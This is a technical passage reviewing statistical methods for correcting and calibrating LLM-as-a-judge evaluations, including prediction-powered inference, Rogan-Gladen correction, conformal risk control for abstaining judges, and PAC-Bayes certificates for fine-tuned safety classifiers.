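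These corrections are worthwhile when the judge is better. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for making them, and tests it on 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had marked 52.5% of the conversations as showing a security risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, flagged 65.5%, 13 points too many. With 100 expert labels and the judge's verdicts on the other 468 conversations, PPI++ gave a 90% interval 0.137 wide, compared with 0.164 from the labels alone. That improvement was equivalent to having 143 labels instead of 100. Handling the five application areas separately raised the equivalent to 157, and assigning more of the labels to cases where the judge was unsure gave 148. An interval from the judge alone was only 0.066 wide but nearly always missed the true rate.

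The gain was modest because the judge's grades correlated only moderately with people's. If the correlation is ρ and the judge's grades are available in unlimited numbers, PPI++ makes each human label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. In the GLIDE test the correlation was 0.59, so plain PPI++ could have made each label worth at most about 1.5. A correlation of 0.9 would make each label worth about 5. The size of the judge's bias doesn't affect this gain, because the correction removes a constant error whether it is 3 points or 13.

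### Youden's J and shared calibration

Rogan-Gladen can be more accurate than prediction-powered inference when the labeled answers come from a different system than the one being graded. Suppose they come from an older system that was right half the time. The judge would accept 62.5% of its answers, so human accuracy is 12.5 points below judged accuracy. Prediction-powered inference applies that difference to the new system and gives 80 − 12.5 = 67.5%, far below the true 76.9%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 76.9% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems.

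Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system can give badly wrong estimates, and recommends checking Youden's J first. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The example judge has a J of 0.65. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so an error of 2 points in the judge's acceptance rate becomes an error of about 3 points for this judge and 20 points for a judge with a J of 0.1.

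When two systems' scores are corrected with the same judge error rates, the corrected difference between them is the difference in acceptance rates divided by J. If the judge treats the two systems' answers differently, dividing by J also magnifies the effect of that difference in treatment. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Two judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right option. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's responses only.

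| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction had the wrong sign and made the error much larger, and its 95% intervals lay entirely below zero. Mistral Large had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the models, and got the sign right, but it overstated Gemma's lead.

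A large difference in J between two systems is a clear warning against sharing a correction, but sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The same danger arises when a developer changes the model, prompt or threshold within a single system, because each change can alter the kinds of answers the judge grades.

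### Putting the corrections into risk control

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on losses from human grades and use the judge only as the gate, as in the tail-risk method with human ratings. The guarantee then directly covers risk as measured by human grades, but people have to grade every calibration answer. For a target of 0.10, that means grading around 1,000 answers if the developer follows the advice of Bates and colleagues.

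Another option is to calibrate on judged losses and bound how far the human risk can exceed the judged risk. After fixing the threshold, the developer draws 200 fresh inputs at random. With a pass-fail loss, people need to grade only the released answers that the judge accepted, because it can't have overrated any others. If 4 of the 200 inputs led to an overrated answer, the exact binomial bound puts the true share at no more than about 4.5%, with 95% confidence. To keep the human risk at or below 0.10, the judged risk must then stay below 0.055. If the guarantee on the judged risk also has a δ of 0.05, the chance that either the guarantee or the binomial bound fails is at most 0.10. The method is cautious because it ignores cases where the judge was too strict. If the developer loosens the threshold afterwards, the bound no longer applies.

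Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, build the correction into the search for a threshold. They use risk-controlling prediction sets, but compute the upper bound at each threshold from the prediction-powered estimate of risk. The guarantee holds even if the machine's labels are wrong. Their experiments were on classifying images and stopping a language model early, so the results don't measure how much a judge would save. The difference between a human and a judged loss can range from −1 to 1, so with 200 labels and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's simple margin for that difference is 0.152, twice the margin for human losses alone. A developer needs a bound that adapts to the variance to get any benefit.

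Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, move the target instead. If the judge flags a share t of bad answers and a share f of good ones, a human failure rate of α corresponds to a flagged share of

α′ = f + (t − f)α.

For the example judge, t is 0.70 and f is 0.05, so a target of 0.10 becomes 0.115. The target rises because the judge's false alarms outnumber its misses when a tenth of the answers are bad. For a lenient judge that flags half of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones, the target falls to 0.059.

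The developer then subtracts a margin for sampling error:

z √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ).

Here n is the number of the judge's verdicts, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers with human labels, and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With 10,000 verdicts, 20 labeled bad answers and 180 labeled good ones, the margin is 0.030. The judge may then flag at most 8.5% of answers, which corresponds to a human failure rate of 5.4%. Under the same bell-curve approximation, the observed failure rate could be at most 6.5% using the 200 human labels alone, and at most 7.2% using PPI++. The approximation is rough with only 20 bad answers.

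If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the limit would be 9.2%, so almost all of the margin comes from having to estimate them. Feng, Shen and colleagues call this loss the oracle gap. Their method beats human labels alone when the judge is good enough. With a judge that flags 90% of bad answers and 2% of good ones, the limit rises from 5.4% to 7.8%. They accept that prediction-powered methods are often more powerful, but prefer to use error rates because these help a developer see what is wrong with a judge and choose a better one.

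### When human graders disagree

All these methods treat the human loss as known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. The choice of procedure can change the risk. Suppose that, for every answer a system gives, three in ten qualified graders would reject it and the rest would accept it. Averaging over graders gives a loss of 0.3, but a majority vote gives 0. A guarantee on human risk therefore has to specify whose grades it covers and how they are combined.

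If the target is the average over graders, one randomly chosen grader per answer is enough. Individual grades will be noisy, so prediction-powered inference needs more labels, but its estimates are still right on average. A single grader isn't enough if the target is a majority verdict, or if the loss depends on whether an average grade reaches a pass mark. Martinon and colleagues point out that experts may also contradict their own earlier grades. They leave both this and disagreement between experts for future versions of GLIDE.

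Plain mistakes by human graders distort the judge's measured error rates, especially when few answers are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and people mislabel 5% of correct and wrong answers alike. On average, they will mark 14 answers as wrong, of which 4.5 are actually correct. A perfect judge would accept those 4.5 and seem to miss 32% of the wrong answers. The failure rate measured from the human labels would also be 14% instead of 10%. Having two people grade each answer and a third settle disagreements would remove most of these mistakes, but it would more than double the cost of each label.

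## Judges that abstain or report a range

Correcting a judge's average error doesn't show which of its verdicts are wrong. A judge with a reliable measure of its uncertainty can leave doubtful cases to people, or report a range of scores instead of a single one. The loss to control is then the judge's own error. For verdicts, this loss is 1 if the judge gives a verdict that differs from the human label, and 0 if it agrees or abstains.

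### Accepting only confident verdicts

The judge returns a verdict and an uncertainty score. A developer uses human-labeled cases to choose a threshold λ for that score. A program then accepts the verdicts with scores below λ and abstains on the rest.

Some of the four main methods limit the conditional risk, which is the error rate among accepted verdicts, and the others limit the joint risk, which is the number of wrong accepted verdicts as a share of all cases.

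| Method | α limits errors among | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Accepted verdicts | With probability at least 1 − δ |
| *SCOPE* | Accepted verdicts | On average over calibration sets |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Accepted verdicts | With probability at least 1 − δ, for thresholds fixed in advance |
| Multi-expert control | All cases | On average over calibration sets |

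If the verdicts will later serve as pass-fail losses, it is useful to know the share of all cases in which the judge gives a wrong verdict. When people grade every case the judge declines, the human risk can exceed the judged risk by at most this share. For example, if the share is 5% and the judged risk is 0.05, the human risk is at most 0.10. This bound is no longer guaranteed if the declined cases are dropped, because dropping them can hide losses, as dropping ungraded answers can.

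### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) introduced this design for pairwise grading. It uses the majority preference of several annotators as the human label. It sets the confidence threshold by fixed-sequence testing, with an exact binomial bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts.

One way to measure a judge's confidence is to prompt it five times, each time with five example preferences from a different annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. On the AlpacaEval dataset, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels also reduced the gap, to 0.113, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating individual annotators.

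If a cheap judge's confidence is too low, the system passes the pair to a stronger one, and it abstains only if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low. On summaries from the TL;DR dataset, the judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the target was 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system judged 55.7% of pairs on average and met the target in 90.8% of splits. GPT-4 gave fewer than half of the verdicts. Using GPT-4 alone and accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 judged 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of splits.

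Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested the method with open models and a target of 85%. With δ = 0.1, it should succeed at least 90% of the time. One set of judges had a success rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval and 90.2% on Chatbot Arena, but only 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Jin and colleagues attribute these failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. This explanation seems incomplete, because fixed-sequence testing remains valid when the error rate rises and falls. Small test sets can account for some failures, since a judge whose true error rate is just below the target will often exceed it on a small sample. But when the confidence score was the judge's token probability, the method never met the target on HH-RLHF, which sampling noise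 can't explain. One possible cause is that a stronger judge receives only the pairs that were difficult for the weaker one, so a threshold calibrated on all pairs would be too loose for it.

The remedy is a small neural network trained on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset to give higher confidence to verdicts people agree with. It raised the success rates to 94.8% on AlpacaEval, 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF.

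### Judging both orders

A judge can be confident merely because it favors the answer in one position. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, therefore show each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities that answer A is better. If the average is p, the uncertainty score is the entropy

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when p is 0.5. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.673, close to the maximum. If both probabilities were 0.9, the entropy would be 0.325.

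This takes two calls per pair and separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than simulated annotators did. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a randomly chosen right verdict had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for simulated annotators. Asking judges to state their confidence worked no better than guessing, with the same figure between 45% and 50% across four judges and three datasets.

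Badshah and colleagues choose the threshold by the same rule as LEC, the earlier method for limiting conditional risk. With α = 0.10 and 1,000 accepted verdicts, the rule allows 99 errors. An exact binomial bound with δ = 0.1 would allow about 87.

The observed error rate, averaged over 1,000 splits, was between 0.097 and 0.099 for every judge and dataset. An average so close to the target suggests that many individual splits exceeded it. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B gave verdicts on 98% of pairs, but it needed to abstain on few because it was right on 89.4% of all pairs without abstaining. Wang and colleagues' counterexample to LEC casts doubt on the theorem, so good results on these datasets don't show that the rule is safe in general.

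### Searching the web before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah et al.) applies the design to short factual answers that a judge grades as true or false without a reference answer. If the judge is unsure, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge then grades again, with a separate threshold for accepting the new verdict. In one case, a judge was certain that Steve Carell voiced a surfing character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but changed its verdict when the search results named Johnny Depp.

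With α = 0.20 and Qwen3-8B as the judge, searching raised the share of answers that received a verdict from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A control that used the search prompt without any search results reached 57% on HotpotQA, so much of the gain there apparently came from changing the prompt.

The 82% and 74% also lack a proven guarantee. The proof covers a single pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the program searches all possible pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. Correcting for this search reduces the shares to 5% and 30%. The correction is probably much too strict, because neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts, and the measured error rates stayed within the target without it. Testing the pairs in an order fixed beforehand would make the correction unnecessary.

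The calibration labels came from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with reference answers, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model, not with people. With α = 0.15 and Qwen3-14B as the judge, 56% of Natural Questions answers received a verdict with these labels, and none did with exact-match labels.

Search results change over time, which could invalidate the thresholds. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, many of the pages were different, but the error rates stayed below their targets.

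### Several judges under one guarantee

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) use conformal risk control with a panel of judges in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*. An abstention has a loss of 0, so their guarantee limits the share of all pairs that get a wrong accepted verdict. They tested the method on 1,800 pairs of replies to conversations, labeled by three annotators who discussed every disagreement.

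Each judge votes for an answer only if the judge's probability is far enough from 0.5, and the panel accepts a strict majority. A shared threshold works badly when the judges come from different models. A distance of 0.05 from 0.5 may indicate a strong preference in one model, while another model's distance regularly exceeds 0.20. With a threshold of 0.20, the first model would almost never vote.

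Calibrating each judge separately and then taking a majority vote can also exceed the error limit. On MSC, a set of long social chats, this method was wrong on 13.9% of all pairs, above the limit of 10%, because the vote itself had not been calibrated. Cheng and colleagues instead keep only the ratios between the judges' thresholds. If the thresholds are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, they multiply all three by a common factor and calibrate that factor on the panel's majority verdicts. With this method, the panel accepted 46.2% of MSC pairs, compared with 39.6% when it averaged the judges' scores and 36.4% when it voted with a shared threshold.

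The proof treats the proportions as fixed, but they are set using the same calibration data. This reuse breaks exchangeability with the new example. The effect is probably small with three judges, and setting the proportions on separate data would remove it.

Asking the strongest model three times, with different prompts and random seeds, worked better than asking three different models. This panel gave verdicts on 49.5% of MSC pairs. Wrong verdicts made up 9.7% of all pairs, which is within the limit, but about one in five of the verdicts given (0.097/0.495 ≈ 0.20).

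### Building a range for a score

For graded answers, a judge can report an interval that is likely to contain the human score. The standard method, conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train a model on separate data to predict the human score from the judge's output.
2. For each of n calibration answers, measure the distance between the predicted and the human score.
3. Sort the distances and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
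4. For a new answer with a predicted score of ŷ, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.10, q is the 90th smallest distance. If the answers are exchangeable, the new answer's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the human score. That probability is an average over all answers and can be lower for particular kinds of answer.

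The simple method gives every answer an interval of the same width. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine methods, most of which adapt the width to the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible grade. They recommend R2CCP for its balance of width and coverage (the share of intervals that contain the human score).

On a whole-number scale, an interval from 2.3 to 4.7 contains only the scores 3 and 4. A program can shrink it to 3–4 without losing coverage, or expand it to 2–5 to include human scores just outside it. Sheng and colleagues found that adjusting the endpoints to permitted scores raised coverage in every setting. Since shrinking can't raise coverage, the improvement must have come from expanding.

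Before this adjustment, several methods covered well under 90% of human scores on reasoning tasks with about 200 examples each. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, R2CCP covered about 85%, and another method covered only 69% on one task. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples caused the shortfall. But a small calibration set shouldn't invalidate the coverage guarantee if the predictor was trained on separate data, so some methods may have used the same examples for training and calibration.

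The lower end of an interval also converts to a cautious loss. This loss can be smaller than the human loss only when the interval misses the human score, which happens for at most a share α of answers. The human risk is therefore at most the average cautious loss plus α. On a scale from 1 to 5, an interval of 4–5 gives a cautious loss of 0.25, while an interval of 1–5 gives the maximum loss of 1 and is useless.

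### What the width shows

A narrow interval means that the human score is easy to predict from the judge's output, but the judge's own score may still be wrong. When GPT-4o mini graded the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5, its scores differed from the human scores by nearly 2 points on average. The R2CCP intervals were only 0.92 wide because the method had learned to correct for this error. Using the midpoint of each interval as the score reduced the average error to 0.49. However, the midpoints' rank correlation with human scores was 0.33, hardly better than the 0.32 for the judge's probability-weighted mean. As with Sahoo and colleagues' regression, most of the improvement came from correcting the overall level of the judge's scores.

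*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that read images and concluded that the width of their intervals depends mainly on task difficulty and the quality of the human scores. With the same judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, and the same method, intervals at 90% coverage averaged 3.05 points wide on a mixed benchmark of 14 kinds of task and 0.68 points on a set of image captions. One person had scored each answer in the mixed benchmark, while several people had scored each caption.

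This comparison changes both the task and the number of annotators, so it can't separate their effects. The results by task are better evidence that difficulty matters. Interval widths ranged from 2.08 points for judging the look of images to 3.50 for questions about infographics, and the order of the tasks was nearly the same for all three judges. The judge matters too. On the captions, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated with human scores at 0.91, while those of Phi-4, a model twice its size, correlated at only 0.13.

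A judge can rank answers fairly well and still have wide intervals. On questions about charts, LLaVA-Critic had a correlation of 0.51, its highest on any task in the mixed benchmark, but its intervals averaged 3.08 points on a scale 4 points long. Such a judge might serve as a gate, but its scores would make poor losses.

After the adjustment to whole numbers, about 98% of intervals on the mixed benchmark contained the human score. Coverage was lowest, at 88.9%, for answers that people had given a 1, where a mistake would hide the largest loss. LLaVA-Critic overrated those answers by 1.73 points on average.

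### Moving a calibration to new data

These intervals lose their guarantee if the new answers differ from the calibration answers. Reweighting the calibration examples can restore it when the developer knows how the mix has changed, as in the earlier example of lawyers' questions. With free text, the developer has to estimate the weights, and two collections of text differ in many ways that don't affect the judge's accuracy. An estimate based on these differences can put nearly all the weight on a few calibration examples.

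*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (2026) proposes reducing each input to a short structured description of the features that explain the judge's errors, and computing the weights from that description alone. In tests that changed the model, topic and way of answering, coverage was closer to the target and more stable than with the other methods tested. The guarantee depends on the description capturing every change that affects the judge's errors. The weights would not correct for a new writing style that misleads the judge but leaves the description unchanged.

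### Certificates for fine-tuned safety judges

All the methods so far need labeled examples that were not used to train the judge. Lamb and colleagues instead use the training examples to bound the error of a fine-tuned judge that classifies every response as safe or unsafe, without abstaining. A judge may have memorized its training examples, so a low error on them is by itself weak evidence that it will do well on new cases. PAC-Bayes theory accounts for this by adding a penalty for complexity, measured here as the number of bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed.

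Before seeing any data, the developer divides the permitted failure probability δ among all possible judges. A judge whose description takes L bits gets a share of 2^−L. If every description marks its own end, these shares add up to at most 1, so the chance that the bound fails for any judge is at most δ. Training can then pick any judge, but one with a long description has a tiny share and needs a wide margin. The certificate is the largest risk R for which

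h(R̂, R) ≤ ( L ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n,

where R̂ is the average loss on the n training examples and h is the function from the tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality.

Fine-tuning usually stores its changes in a small add-on called an adaptor. With LoRA, the most common kind, the descriptions took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and the certificates were useless. Lamb and colleagues' smallest adaptor changes a single number in each of a model's 32 layers and stores it in 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. Each layer would normally also need its own 16-bit scale factor, but sharing one factor across all the layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

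The saving matters most with little data. If a judge misclassifies 5% of the smallest dataset's 792 training examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a certificate of about 19% for the 80-bit adaptor and 52% for the 576-bit one, after adding a few bits to each to mark the end of the description.

Lamb and colleagues certify two losses. The certificate for 0–1 loss bounds the share of responses the judge misclassifies, and the one for Brier loss bounds the average squared error of the judge's stated probabilities. The Brier certificate is useful when a system blocks responses above some probability of being unsafe, but it doesn't bound the error rate at any particular threshold.

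In tests of five safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, the version with a shared scale factor had the best certificate in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. On BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 examples, its certificates under 0–1 loss were between 0.169 and 0.226, compared with 1 for LoRA. The simpler adaptors had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's, so a developer who wants the most accurate judge would still choose LoRA.

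Testing on held-out data can give a much tighter bound. If the developer trained on half of the 792 examples and the judge misclassified 5% of the other 396, the exact binomial bound would be about 7%. That bound covers one fixed judge and doesn't depend on how complicated the judge is. With the certificate, the developer can train on every label and choose among judges after seeing all the data, though the choice takes a few extra bits. The developer has to recompute the certificate, like a calibrated threshold, if the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of user requests changes.
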